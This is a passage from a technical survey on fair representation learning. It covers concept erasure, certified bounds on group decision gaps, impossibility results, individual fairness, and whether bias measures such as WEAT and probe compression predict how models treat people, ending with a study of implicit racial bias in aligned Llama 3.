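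Another erasure method made the tube easier to predict among patients with the same diagnosis. It estimates how the average vector differs between patients with and without a tube, then subtracts that difference from the vector of every patient with a tube. Part of the difference comes from pneumothorax, so the subtraction marks these patients much as LEACE's shift marks group A in the example. A neural network's AUROC for predicting the tube within a diagnosis rose from 0.877 on the original vectors to 0.944 after the subtraction.

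### Weaker associations

The X-ray study covers only one pair of attributes, and the researchers had explored those data before they fixed their hypotheses. The celebrity photographs provide a broader test, with 85 pairs whose |β| ranges from 0 to 0.684, the value for smiling and high cheekbones. After LEACE, the mean conditional AUROC ranged from 0.860 to 0.900 across the four image models. LEACE left 91.5% to 97.3% of the original leakage within labels, measured as the AUROC's excess over 0.5.

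These figures provide little evidence about the conflict between the two targets. Neural networks did almost as well without the task label, with an average difference of only 0.003 between the two kinds of test. Most of the information the networks detected is nonlinear, which LEACE is not designed to remove. The results for linear probes are more relevant. On vectors from CLIP, a linear probe given the task label had an average AUROC of 0.579 within labels, and 0.619 for the third of pairs with the strongest associations.

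For the third of pairs with the strongest association, TC-LEACE removed about two thirds of the linear task loss that LEACE caused in comparisons across groups. For the weakest third, it was very slightly worse than LEACE, perhaps because it can remove a second direction for no benefit. Over all 85 pairs, the improvement failed the researchers' pre-set significance test after they corrected for the number of tests. The evidence for TC-LEACE therefore comes from strongly associated attributes. An owner can check in advance whether it is likely to help, since predictions computed from the original vectors explained 92% to 96% of the variation in LEACE's cross-group loss.

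### Which definition fits which purpose

When a label records a real difference between groups, marginal independence forces errors. Petersen and colleagues give the example of breast cancer, which a useful classifier must diagnose more often in women than in men. If a program accepts the same share a of both groups, its error rate in each group is at least the difference between a and that group's true rate. The two error rates therefore add up to at least |β|, the gap between the true rates. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) proves a bound of this kind for any representation that satisfies demographic parity. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) points out that at least one group must have an error rate of at least half the gap, which is 25% when the label rates are 80% and 30%. Conditional independence doesn't force these errors, because a perfect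 classifier satisfies equalized odds.

Marginal independence can also require a model to treat similar people differently. In the LEACE column, two people with the same label get different scores because they belong to different groups. Marginal independence also doesn't prevent careless selection. *Classification* describes a company that satisfies demographic parity by hiring at the same rate from two groups, but selects diligently in one and carelessly in the other. The carelessly selected group then builds up a worse record at work.

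Conditional independence doesn't rule out bias that is already in the task label. Suppose men and women are equally qualified for a job, but a firm's past managers hired 80% of the men and 30% of the women who applied. If the task label is "hired", a representation that copies the managers' decisions is conditionally independent of gender, and a classifier that repeats those decisions has an error rate of zero for both genders. TC-LEACE would have nothing to remove from such a representation. Marginal independence would rule the representation out, which is a strong reason to prefer marginal independence when the label reflects discrimination. *Classification* suggests that when people can't agree on an adequate label, the right response may be not to train a classifier.

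Marginal independence may also be justified when groups have an equal claim to something scarce, regardless of the labels. Petersen and colleagues grant that equal acceptance rates may be desirable when hospitals allocate limited resources or prioritise patients, but usually not when they predict disease.

An accurate label can still be too coarse. Suppose sick patients in one group usually have an advanced form of a disease and those in another group usually have an early form, but both are labelled only "sick". Conditional independence requires the vectors of sick patients to have the same distribution in both groups, so the model must give some patients whose disease differs in severity the same vector, and therefore the same predicted risk. Petersen and colleagues see this as a reason not to require either kind of independence from a representation, since developers can equalise error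 rates directly without making the distributions of predicted risk identical.

Even with equal error rates, a positive result can also be more reliable in one group than in another. If a test detects 90% of true cases and wrongly flags 10% of people without the condition in both groups, a positive result is correct 97% of the time in a group where 80% have the condition, but only 79% of the time in a group where 30% do. Benger and Ligett, in *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*, describe this conflict between equalized odds and calibration within groups as unavoidable except in trivial cases. A doctor would need to know the patient's group to judge from the result how likely the patient is to have the condition.

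For privacy, the choice depends on what the recipient is allowed to learn. He et al. argue that a hospital that shares vectors for diagnosing pneumothorax has already accepted whatever the diagnosis reveals about chest tubes, so only the extra information counts as a leak. If the hospital wants to prevent any guess about treatment, that argument fails, and TC-LEACE's 0.857 across all patients is worse than LEACE's 0.804.

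Conditional independence also requires someone to choose the label before editing the vectors. *Classification* warns that an employer could discriminate by demanding more education than a job needs, and a test that compares only applicants with equal education would not detect this. An edit computed for one label does not guarantee independence within the categories of another. Both definitions are harder to satisfy when recipients have several different tasks.

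## Guarantees about the decisions later made from a representation

An organisation that shares representations often can't control, or even know, what others will do with them. In *Learning Fair Representations*, Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013) propose that an impartial party convert each person's record into a sanitised representation, and that a vendor, such as a bank, then train whatever classifier it likes on the result. They write that such a representation can "turn any classification algorithm into a fair classifier".

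Their method places a set of *prototypes* in the space of people's records and gives each person a probability of belonging to each prototype, with higher probabilities for closer ones. Training aims to make each prototype's average probability the same in both groups, while keeping the probabilities useful for reconstructing the original records and predicting a task label.

Even if training achieves the first aim exactly, the promise depends on what the vendor receives. Suppose the impartial party draws one prototype for each person, using that person's probabilities, and passes on only that prototype. The prototypes then have the same distribution in both groups, so every decision based on them alone satisfies demographic parity. But if the vendor receives the probabilities themselves, equal averages give only linear guardedness, which still allows unequal decisions. For example, if everyone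 in group A has a probability of 0.6 for one prototype, while half of group B has 0.9 and half has 0.3, a vendor that accepts everyone above 0.5 accepts all of A and half of B. Zemel and colleagues' proof concerns average scores, and they note that it relies on their classifier being linear.

### From the best probe to the largest gap

Some information about the group usually remains, so a data owner needs to know how unequal decisions could become. For a region S of the space, P_A(S) and P_B(S) are the shares of groups A and B whose vectors lie in S. Any program that makes yes-or-no decisions from the vectors alone accepts the people whose vectors lie in some region S, so its acceptance rates for the two groups differ by |P_A(S) − P_B(S)|. The *total variation distance* between the groups is the largest value of this difference over all regions, so no program's gap can exceed it.

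Every such program also works as a probe that guesses "A" for the people it accepts and "B" for the rest. Its *balanced accuracy*, the average of its accuracy on the two groups, is

½ [P_A(S) + 1 − P_B(S)] = ½ + ½ [P_A(S) − P_B(S)]

The best possible probe uses the region where the difference is largest, so

largest possible gap = total variation distance = 2 × (best balanced accuracy) − 1

If no probe of any kind can exceed 60% accuracy, no program can have a gap above 0.2. A program can reach this limit by accepting everyone whom the best probe labels "A". The limit also holds for random decisions, because they are mixtures of fixed ones, and for each outcome separately when a decision has several.

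This is the 2ε limit from Ravfogel and colleagues' accuracy definition when the classifiers are linear and the groups are equally common. Balanced accuracy extends the limit to groups of any size. In the earlier example with 90 people from A and 10 from B, a score identified the group for 90% of people, no better than always guessing "A". Its balanced accuracy was 94%, which gives the correct gap of 0.89 between the groups' acceptance rates.

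### Gaps and ratios

The link between predicting the group and treating it unequally goes back to Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*. In US law, a selection process has *disparate impact* if it appears neutral but has widely different outcomes for different groups. Feldman and colleagues use a rule of thumb from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, under which a process fails if one group's selection rate is 80% or less of another's. (Failing doesn't make the process illegal, since an employer can argue business necessity.)

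Suppose a process selects a share s of the disadvantaged group and fails the rule. It must then select a share of at least 1.25s of the other group, so the two selection rates differ by at least s/4, and its decisions predict the group with a balanced accuracy of at least ½ + s/8. If nobody can predict the group that well, every process that selects a share s of the disadvantaged group satisfies the rule.

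The threshold depends heavily on s. It is 55% for a process that selects 40% of the disadvantaged group, but 50.25% for one that selects 2%. If the best probe has a balanced accuracy of 60%, the rule is guaranteed to hold only for processes that select more than 80% of the disadvantaged group. A firm that hired 5% of one group and nobody from the other would have a gap of 0.05, well within the limit of 0.2. A limit on the gap therefore gives little protection when few people are selected, as in hiring for a sought-after job.

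Feldman and colleagues also describe a repair that gives both groups the same distribution of values while preserving each person's rank within their group. In their invented example, women's test scores have a mean of 550 and a standard deviation of 100, while men's have a mean of 400 and a standard deviation of 50. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 are each two standard deviations above their group's mean, so both receive 625.

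This removes all information about the group from a single column of data. But the method repairs each column separately, so combinations of columns can still reveal the group. In the four-point example, each coordinate is 1 for half of each group and −1 for the other half, so the repair would change nothing, and the two coordinates together would still determine the group.

### Why the best probe found is not the ceiling

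The formula requires the best possible probe, but an auditor has only the best one found so far. Feldman and colleagues propose training a support vector machine to predict the group and certifying the data if the classifier's error is high enough. They state that the proof assumes an optimal classifier. With a weaker one, the computed limit is too low, so the auditor may certify data that permit a much larger gap.

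*Fair Representation* (Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli, 2021) shows how large the mistake can be. The researchers trained a network to recognise faces while hiding gender, then tried several probes on its vectors. Logistic regression had a balanced accuracy of 52.6%, which would put the largest possible gap at 0.05. A support vector machine reached 75.7%, so there is a program with a gap of about 0.51. Even the paper's standard adversary, a seven-layer neural network, reached only 74.5%.

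More probes would raise this lower limit on the largest gap, but without further assumptions, no finite sample can rule out every hidden pattern in long vectors.

### A real limit from finitely many cells

In *FARE*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2023) make the representation so coarse that they can write down the best probe instead of searching for it. They train a decision tree, which sorts people into cells by a series of questions about their records, and give everyone in the same cell the same vector. In one six-cell tree, for example, a cell contains people over 24 with at least a bachelor's degree and a job in management, business or science.

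With finitely many cells, the best probe guesses whichever group has the larger share of its members in a person's cell. Its balanced accuracy is half the sum of the larger shares across all cells. Suppose the shares in three cells are 50%, 30% and 20% for group A and 40%, 30% and 30% for group B. The best balanced accuracy is ½ (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.3), or 55%, so no program that sees only the cell can have a gap above 0.1.

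The true shares are unknown, so the method estimates them and allows for sampling error in three steps, each on a separate set of people:

1. *Group sizes.* Use the training data to bound how common each group is in the population, with a 0.5% chance of error.
2. *Cells.* Count each group's members in every cell of a validation set that played no part in building the tree. From these counts, compute an upper limit on how well anyone can guess the group in each cell. Exact confidence intervals for proportions keep the chance of any error across all the cells to 4%.
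3. *Average.* Use the test data to average the limits, weighting each cell by the number of people in it, and add a margin for sampling error. This has another 0.5% chance of error.

The errors add up to at most 5%, so doubling the final figure and subtracting 1 gives a limit that holds with 95% confidence for every classifier at once. The procedure requires no assumption about how the data are distributed. Jovanović and colleagues point out that earlier bounds held only for particular distributions or kinds of classifier, only on average over possible samples, or only if a small neural network was as good as the best adversary.

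Because of the second step, a tree with more cells needs more validation data to certify the same limit. Suppose the groups are equally common and the tree has 100 cells, each with 500 people in the validation set, exactly half from each group. The sample shows no dependence between group and cell, but the true share of one group in a cell could still be about 58%, and the certified limit would be about 0.16. With 5,000 people per cell, the limit would be about 0.05.

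The researchers tested the method on census records from California, with sex as the protected attribute and whether income exceeded $50,000 as the task label. Always guessing the more common label would be right 64% of the time. The "measured gap" in the table is for a neural network trained on the cells.

| Priority when building the tree | Maximum number of cells | Accuracy | Measured gap | Certified limit |
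|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 3 | 73.5% | 0.001 | 0.028 |
| Fairness | 50 | 77.7% | 0.004 | 0.082 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 78.6% | 0.081 | 0.138 |
| Accuracy | 50 | 81.2% | 0.058 | 0.303 |

On a set of health records grouped by whether people were above or below 60, one representation gave 79.3% accuracy, with a measured gap of 0.262 and a certified limit of 0.391. The researchers trained 24 more classifiers on it, half to predict the task label and half to be as unfair as possible. All 24 had gaps below the limit. But some of those trained only to predict the task label had larger gaps than the original network, so measuring one classifier would have understated the risk even from users who don't intend to discriminate.

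These certificates are valid, but they allow large gaps between groups. A limit of 0.391, for example, permits a program that accepts 70% of one group and 31% of the other. When the researchers used the health representations for new tasks, some measured gaps were below 0.2 while their certified limits were as high as 0.73.

The most accurate trees lost at most about 1.5 percentage points of accuracy compared with the unprotected data. These experiments used tables of census and health records, not text or images. The same certification procedure would work for any representation with finitely many values, including one made by clustering vectors. When Jovanović and colleagues clustered the census records without regard to sex, both the measured gaps and the certified limits were much worse than with the tree.

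Publishing the lowest of several certificates creates the same problem as reporting the lowest of several probe scores. If a data owner computes 20 certificates, allowing each one only a 0.25% chance of error restores overall confidence to 95% but makes the limits looser.

### When different people apply

A certificate of this kind assumes that the later decisions concern people from the same population as the sample. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) proves that no useful representation can guarantee demographic parity for every population. Any representation with at least two values allows a program that accepts some people and rejects others. One group must then include people the program accepts, while the other includes people it rejects. In a population made up of only those people, the two groups' acceptance rates are 100% and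 0%.

Suppose a representation has two cells, for people with and without a degree, and a program accepts everyone with a degree.

| Applicants | Group A with a degree | Group B with a degree | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original population | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Twice as many from A, otherwise the same | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Applicants for a different job | 90% | 20% | 0.7 |
| Worst case | 100% | 0% | 1 |

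The representation and the program are the same in every row. A certificate computed on the original population would be correct for that population but badly wrong for the third row.

The second row matters because Lechner and colleagues illustrate the problem with a change in group sizes. A training set might have 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from the other, while a bank branch has 80 and 37 applicants. Their definition of demographic parity compares acceptance rates within the groups, so a change in size alone doesn't affect it. The problem arises when the applicants from each group differ from that group's members in the training set. Small pools also add random variation. If the true acceptance rate were 50% in both groups, a gap of 10 percentage points at this branch would be unremarkable.

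The theorem allows the population to change without limit. But if group A's distribution over the cells moves by a total variation distance of at most x, and group B's by at most y, the largest possible gap rises by at most x + y. In the third row, the distributions moved by 0.4 and 0.3, and the gap rose by exactly 0.7. A data owner who can sample the new applicants can also compute a new certificate from their cells and groups, without knowing anything about the vendor's program.

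### Two tasks and different kinds of user

Equalized odds is harder to guarantee, because it depends on the task label. Lechner and colleagues consider two tasks with different labels in one fixed population, where the groups have different rates of positive labels in at least one task. They prove that no representation can allow perfect accuracy on both tasks and also ensure that every classifier satisfies equalized odds for both. (Two tasks with exactly opposite labels are an exception that the theorem overlooks, since a representation containing only one of the labels meets every condition.)

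In the proof, perfect accuracy on both tasks means that a classifier can recover both labels from the representation. Each label can then serve as a classifier for the other task, so each must satisfy equalized odds when judged against the other. Comparing the error rates shows that each label must be equally common in the two groups.

For example, suppose 80% of group A and 30% of group B repay their loans. Half of each group speaks Spanish, and speaking Spanish is unrelated to repayment within each group. A bank wants to predict repayment, and a firm wants to hire Spanish speakers. If the representation contains both labels, the firm could select people by repayment instead. Among Spanish speakers, it would then accept 80% of A and 30% of B, a gap of 50 percentage points in true positive rates. Removing the repayment label would prevent this, but the bank needs that label.

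Of course, a firm that wanted Spanish speakers would have no reason to do this. Lechner and colleagues therefore define fairness separately for users with different aims:

- A *malicious* user wants to disadvantage a group. A representation is safe only if every possible classifier is fair.
- An *accuracy-driven* user minimises errors and ignores fairness. Here it is enough that every classifier with the lowest possible error is fair.
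- A *fairness-driven* user looks for a rule that is both accurate and fair, so the representation only has to allow one.

The representation with both labels doesn't guarantee fairness if the user is malicious, but it does for the other users, because a perfectly accurate classifier satisfies equalized odds. The two-task theorem is therefore a result about malicious users. If a representation doesn't allow perfect accuracy, users who aim for accuracy can make unfair decisions too.

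Whether removing a column of data makes decisions fairer also depends on the user's aim. Removing a column can never increase the worst unfairness a malicious user could cause, and it can never give a fairness-driven user a new fair option. For an accuracy-driven user, the effect depends on the other columns. Suppose groups A and B each have 60 qualified and 40 unqualified applicants. An employer with no other information minimises errors by accepting everyone, so the false positive rate is 100% in both groups. Adding a column that identifies only the unqualified members of A lowers A's rate to zero and leaves B's at 100%. But if the employer already has a column that identifies the unqualified members of B, adding the column about A makes both rates zero. Lechner and colleagues prove that many ordinary features can have opposite effects like this, and conclude that a single feature can't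 be judged fair or unfair without the rest of the representation.

### A guarantee for tasks that the representation predicts well

Shen and colleagues prove a positive result for the same setting, in which the data owner doesn't know the later tasks. The result applies when the representation reveals little about the group but a lot about the task label.

Suppose 25% of each group has a positive label, and a reader can tell anyone's label from their vector without error. People with positive and negative labels then occupy separate regions, so the total variation distance between the groups is

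0.25 × (distance among positives) + 0.75 × (distance among negatives)

If the total is at most 0.1, the distance among positives is at most 0.4, so no program can have a gap above 0.4 in true positive rates, even if its user is malicious. If the total is zero, both parts are zero and every program satisfies equalized odds.

The argument fails if the vectors don't reveal the label. In the four-point example, the second coordinate was independent of the group overall but determined the group among people with a positive label. A program that reads only that coordinate can therefore accept every positive from A and none from B.

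Shen and colleagues cover the cases in between. Let α be the total variation distance between the groups. Let τ be 1 minus the distance between people with positive and negative labels, so τ is 0 when the vectors determine the label perfectly and 1 when they contain no information about it. Given α, τ, the group sizes and the label rates, they use linear programming to find the worst possible gap in true positive rates, false positive rates and several other measures of group fairness. They prove that each of these gaps is at most a constant times the larger of α and τ.

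This positive result is compatible with the impossibility results. Shen and colleagues assume that the population stays the same, while Lechner and colleagues' result on demographic parity lets it change. The two-task theorem also keeps the population fixed, but it requires exact equalized odds when label rates differ. In that case α and τ can't both be zero, because marginal and conditional independence conflict. In the loan example, α is 0.5, so the formula for equal label rates allows a gap of up to 1 in true positive rates for the language task. That is the largest gap possible, so the positive result guarantees nothing useful about that representation, even though it applies.

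The experiments show how good the prediction has to be. One used census records, with gender as the protected attribute and income as the label. Another used images of objects grouped by colour, which was unrelated to their other attributes.

| Task | Balanced accuracy, group | Balanced accuracy, task | Computed limit on the gap in true positive rates | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 57.3% | 68.1% | 1 | 0.038 |
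| Object's shape | 50.7% | 84.6% | 0.336 | 0.007 |
| Background colour | 50.7% | 96.1% | 0.106 | 0.004 |

For income, the limit is useless because no gap can exceed 1. The researchers argue that tasks outside the guarantee matter less because their predictions would be inaccurate and people would be unlikely to use them. This argument is weak for malicious users, who don't need accuracy. It also assumes that users would notice the inaccuracy and care about it, but the income predictor's accuracy was well above the 50% expected from guessing.

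The computed limits also aren't certificates in the sense of Jovanović and colleagues, because they rely on neural networks to estimate α and τ. If a better task classifier exists, the true limit is lower than the computed one, so the computed limit still holds. But the true limit may be higher if a better probe for the group exists, as it did for the face vectors. No predictor in the experiments exceeded its computed limit, but none was trained to be unfair.

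### Similar outcomes for similar people

All these guarantees compare groups, so they can hold even if a program treats individuals badly, as with the company that selected diligently from one group and carelessly from the other. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) instead proposes *individual fairness*, which requires similar people to have similar chances.

The definition starts with a number d(x, y) between 0 and 1 that measures how different two people are for the purposes of a task. A program M gives each person a probability for every possible outcome. It is individually fair if, for every pair of people,

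total variation distance between M(x) and M(y) ≤ d(x, y)

A Lipschitz condition limits how differently a rule can treat two people, based on the distance between them. For a yes-or-no decision, two people at a distance of 0.1 can differ by at most 10 percentage points in their chance of acceptance. Treating everyone identically always satisfies the condition, so Dwork and colleagues use linear programming to find the rule that serves the vendor best among those that satisfy it.

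Individual fairness can also protect decisions made later. Suppose a trusted data owner uses an individually fair rule to assign each person randomly to a category, and gives the vendor only the category. The chances that two people x and y fall into any set of categories the vendor accepts differ by at most d(x, y), so the vendor's decisions are individually fair too. This guarantee holds for each pair of people and doesn't depend on who else applies, unlike a limit on the gap between groups. However, Zemel and colleagues point out that the method computes a rule for a given set of people and has no procedure for newcomers.

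The guarantee no longer holds if the vendor sees the probabilities instead of the random category. The vendor could then accept someone with a probability of 0.51 and reject someone with 0.49, however similar they are. Ordinary embeddings have the same weakness, because a classifier can put its boundary between two almost identical vectors. So if an encoder isn't random, the data owner can show that similar people get nearby vectors, but proving individual fairness also requires the user to show that the classifier's decision doesn't change between those vectors. A malicious user could refuse to show this. Jovanović and colleagues list several methods for learning individually fair representations, including Ruoss and colleagues' *Learning certified individually fair representations* from 2020, and treat their goal as different from limiting group gaps.

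Individual fairness limits the gap between two groups' acceptance rates only if the groups are similar under d. Suppose groups A and B are the same size, and each member of A can be paired with a different member of B so that the average distance within pairs is 0.05. Two people's chances of acceptance can differ by at most the distance between them, so the groups' acceptance rates differ by at most 0.05. The smallest average distance that any pairing achieves is the *earthmover distance*. Dwork and colleagues prove that individual fairness implies approximate demographic parity exactly when this distance is small. If everyone in A is at a distance of 0.6 from everyone in B, an individually fair program can accept 80% of A and 20% of B.

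The value of the guarantee therefore depends mostly on the choice of d. Dwork and colleagues call access to a suitable distance measure one of the most challenging parts of their framework, and suggest that a regulator or civil rights organisation could supply one and open it to public debate. Zemel and colleagues object that the framework partly replaces the problem of fair classification with the problem of finding a fair distance. Comparing records column by column is inadequate. *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026) gives the example of a young, obese person and an old, fit person, whose records look very different even though their risk of stroke may be similar.

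The measure can also reproduce bias in the data. Suppose a flawed test gives members of B scores that are 10 points too low. If d compares raw scores, equally able people from the two groups count as different, and an individually fair program may favour those from A. Adding 10 points to B's scores before comparing them would correct this, and Dwork and colleagues mention that some college admissions offices make such adjustments for disadvantaged students. *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (2024) changes the condition instead of the measure. The new condition lets a program use group membership, so two people with identical records can receive different predictions if demographic parity requires it.

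## Whether measures of a representation predict how a model treats people

Most bias measures come without any proof about the decisions a model later makes. They would still be useful if representations with better scores usually led to fairer treatment. Researchers can check this by measuring bias in both the vectors and the task behaviour of many models.

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, compared intrinsic bias with application bias in hundreds of models. They chose WEAT, which compares cosine similarities between lists of words, because it was the most widely used measure. They counted 34 conference papers since January 2020 that used it or its version for sentences.

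### WEAT scores and errors in two tasks

Each experiment started with an embedding made by word2vec or fastText, which builds a word's vector partly from fragments of its spelling. The researchers computed the WEAT effect size, trained a program to do a task using the fixed vectors, and measured how much better the program worked for one group than for another. They then made the embedding less biased or more biased and measured both again.

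The researchers changed the bias in two ways. First, they removed sentences from the text before training the embedding, never more than 5% of it. Removing some sentences like "She was a talented housekeeper" reduces bias, and removing some like "He was a talented housekeeper" increases it. Second, they used an algorithm called Attract-Repel, which moves chosen words in a finished embedding closer together or further apart. They avoided methods that project out a gender direction because Gonen and Goldberg had found that those methods leave a word's neighbours in place. The researchers therefore expected them to change WEAT scores without changing results on the task.

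One task was a pronoun test like Zhao and colleagues', with sentences that follow stereotypes and sentences that reverse them. The other was detecting hate speech in English and Spanish tweets. For English, the researchers hand-labelled 10,000 test tweets as targeting men, women or neither. They measured the gap between groups in recall (the true positive rate) and precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct).

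The paper covers 32 combinations of WEAT test, embedding and gap, using two kinds of embedding and two gaps for each test. Each English task has three tests, and Spanish has two, one for bias against women and one for bias against migrants. The paper shows each combination in a scatterplot and describes the correlations in words.

| Task | Correlation between WEAT and the gap |
|---|---|
| Pronouns, English | Moderate and positive with word2vec, none with fastText |
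| Hate speech, English | None overall. For recall, positive after editing vectors and negative after changing the text |
| Hate speech against women, Spanish | Never positive. Negative for precision with fastText |
| Hate speech against migrants, Spanish | Positive only for recall with fastText after changing the text. Negative for precision with word2vec |

The relationship was clearest in the pronoun task, as the researchers had expected. WEAT and the test sentences both use career words, so moving "she" closer to a career word directly helps a program link the two. It is less obvious why the distance between "she" and "career" should affect whether a program detects a slur.

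The English hate-speech result is worse for WEAT than a lack of correlation. A lower WEAT score went with a smaller recall gap when the researchers edited the vectors, but with a larger one when they changed the training text. A user who knows only that WEAT fell therefore can't tell whether the gap shrank or grew.

The researchers chose which words to move or which sentences to drop using lists they had expanded from WEAT's own words, so they were deliberately changing the score. This is the right test for someone who wants to use WEAT to judge a debiasing method, but it doesn't show whether a high WEAT score predicts trouble in unaltered embeddings, where Goodhart's law would not yet apply. The study also covers only classification tasks and embeddings with one vector per word.

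Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues advise researchers to measure bias in the application itself. That works for an application that already exists, but an organisation that publishes a language model also needs to know about bias in the applications that others will build on it.

### Fair decisions from unchanged vectors

Orgad and colleagues worked in the opposite direction. They changed the training data for a task, then looked at what this did to the vectors. Their main model was RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, with a linear layer on top that predicts a person's occupation from a biography. Training adjusted both parts. Besides the original biographies, they used three altered sets:

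- *Subsampled:* they dropped biographies until each occupation had equal numbers of men and women.
- *Oversampled:* they repeated biographies to reach the same balance.
- *Scrubbed:* they deleted first names and gendered words such as "she" and "husband".

To measure behaviour, they computed the gap in true positive rates between women and men for each occupation and correlated it with the share of women in that occupation. A high correlation means the model recognises women more reliably in mostly female occupations and men more reliably in mostly male ones. The correlation measures the pattern of the gaps, not their size, so halving every gap would leave it unchanged.

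They measured the representation with a *compression* probe. Suppose you want to send a list of people's genders to someone who already has those people's vectors. Each label takes 1 bit to send if you don't use the vectors. But a probe trained on the labels sent so far can predict the next ones, and a label that it predicts confidently and correctly takes only a fraction of a bit. Compression is the total number of bits needed without the probe divided by the number needed with it, so a value of 4 means an average of a quarter of a bit per person. Unlike ordinary accuracy, which depends only on how well a probe does at the end of training, compression also depends on how quickly it learns.

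They also computed CEAT, a version of WEAT for models that give a word a different vector in each sentence. The figures are averages over ten training runs.

| Training data | Compression | CEAT | Correlation of gap with share of women | Same, after retraining the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.22 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Oversampled | 8.52 | 0.29 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Subsampled | 3.57 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
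| Scrubbed | 1.70 | 0.23 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Subsampling was by far the best method judged by behaviour. But it barely changed compression, so gender was still easy to read from the vectors. To find out whether this mattered, the researchers froze the language model and retrained only the last layer on the original, unbalanced biographies. The correlation rose from 0.32 to 0.70. CEAT did not predict this rise, because it showed no significant difference between any of the models.

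Another experiment confirms that the improvement could come from the last layer alone. The researchers kept the released version of RoBERTa fixed and trained only a last layer on the subsampled biographies. The correlation was 0.15. Since the vectors hadn't changed, the layer must have learned to rely less on the gender information in them.

This is why Orgad and colleagues had to measure both the vectors and the decisions. A firm that uses the subsampled model as it stands, on similar biographies, gets decisions with a correlation of 0.32. A firm that takes the language model and trains its own last layer on unbalanced records gets a correlation closer to 0.70, a problem that testing the first firm's decisions would not reveal. Testing the vectors alone would have missed the improvement in the first firm's decisions.

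Orgad and colleagues conclude that compression predicts how much bias will return. This held for the scrubbed model, which had the lowest compression and whose correlation rose by only 0.01. But the scrubbed and subsampled models ended with almost the same correlation, 0.71 and 0.70, even though gender was much harder to extract from the scrubbed one. On this measure, compression predicted how much bias changed better than it predicted how much remained.

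Some of the bias did not return after retraining. The researchers also measured the gap between men and women in how reliable a predicted occupation was. Subsampling cut this gap from 9.45 to 1.22, and retraining raised it only to 1.32.

Compression did better on the pronoun task, where it explained 82% of the variation in the gap between stereotyped and reversed sentences before retraining and 71% after. CEAT explained 25% before and less than 1% after. For occupations, compression explained only 5% of the variation in the gap's correlation with the share of women before retraining and 30% after. These figures come from repeated runs of a few training methods, counted as separate data points, so they are weak evidence about other methods.

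The two probes also measured different things. In the pronoun task, the probe had to predict the *stereotypical* gender of an occupation from its vector, with the pronouns in the sentence masked. In the biography task, it predicted the gender of the person described, which the text often states outright. An untrained copy of RoBERTa with random weights had a compression of 5.61 on the biographies, higher than the trained model's 4.12. A high score on that task can mean only that the vectors preserve words like "he" and "she".

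### How the choice of text changes a probe's result

Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, work out how much a probe's score depends on the share of texts that contain a cue to the group. Call this share α, and suppose that a text with a cue makes the group obvious while a text without one reveals nothing. AUROC compares one random text from each group. If at least one of the two has a cue, a good probe ranks them correctly, and if neither does, it can only guess. The chance that neither does is (1 − α)², so the highest possible AUROC is

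1 − (1 − α)²/2

This is the limiting case of a formula that Hai and Li prove for cues of any strength. With the same model producing the vectors, the AUROC is 1 if every text has a cue, at most 0.755 if 30% do, and at most 0.595 if 10% do.

Small audits can also miss gender information. With 50 texts from each group, a useless probe will score above 0.595 about 5% of the time by luck, so an auditor using the usual 5% threshold would ignore anything lower. If one text in ten has a gender cue, even the best probe averages 0.595 and falls below the threshold about half the time. The auditor might then report that the model contains no gender information, although the model separates men from women perfectly whenever the text has a cue.

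Researchers usually test representations on sentences that all contain a cue, but many texts in ordinary use contain none. Hai and Li suggest that this is one reason scores for representations predict behaviour so poorly. The formula assumes that texts without an explicit cue reveal nothing, which isn't true of biographies, where occupation alone is a clue.

Differences between measures may also partly explain the missing correlation. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) attributes conflicting findings to researchers using one metric for the pretrained model and another for the task, and proposes a shared score for each occupation instead. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) notes that studies of prompted models and of text generation have found stronger links than early studies of word embeddings did.

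### When more information about race reduced a bias score

*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reports a case where a model with less information about a group seems to be more biased in how it treats that group. All erasure methods rest on the opposite assumption. The study compared versions of Meta's Llama 3 language model before and after *alignment*, the further training that developers use to make a model helpful and keep it from producing harmful text.

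The test uses 9,232 prompts of two kinds. An *explicit* prompt asks how much the model agrees with a statement, for example that black is more related to "grenade" and white to "walkman". An *implicit* prompt lists the two objects and tells the model to write "black" or "white" after each, using each word once. Other prompts replace the objects with words for guilt and innocence, or with pleasant and unpleasant adjectives. The bias score is the share of answers that link black with the negative word. An unbiased model should score about 0% on explicit prompts and 50% on implicit ones, where it has to choose.

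In the version with 70 billion parameters, alignment cut explicit bias from 49.6% to 8.1% but raised implicit bias from 64.1% to 91.4%.

To look for a cause, Sun and colleagues examined the smaller 8B version. They took its internal vectors for "black" and "white" from an implicit prompt and inserted them into a question about whether an unnamed word refers to race or colour. In the aligned model, the vectors shifted the answer towards colour by almost exactly as much as vectors from a prompt that explicitly called the words colours. In the unaligned model, they favoured neither answer strongly. Sun and colleagues infer that alignment teaches a model to avoid racist answers when it represents a word as racial, but that this training has no effect when it represents the word as a colour.

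They tested this by replacing the vectors for "black" and "white" with vectors from the phrase "Race: black and white". Implicit bias in the aligned 8B model fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. The replacement worked best in the early layers and had little effect after layer 18 of 32. Fine-tuning the model on 431 examples in which "black" and "white" referred to race lowered implicit bias further, to about 42%.

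If these scores measure racial bias, the premise behind erasure, that less race information means less bias, does not hold in general. The aligned model would have looked like an improvement on a probe for race information in the vectors for "black" and "white". But its answers were more biased, and restoring the information made them less biased.

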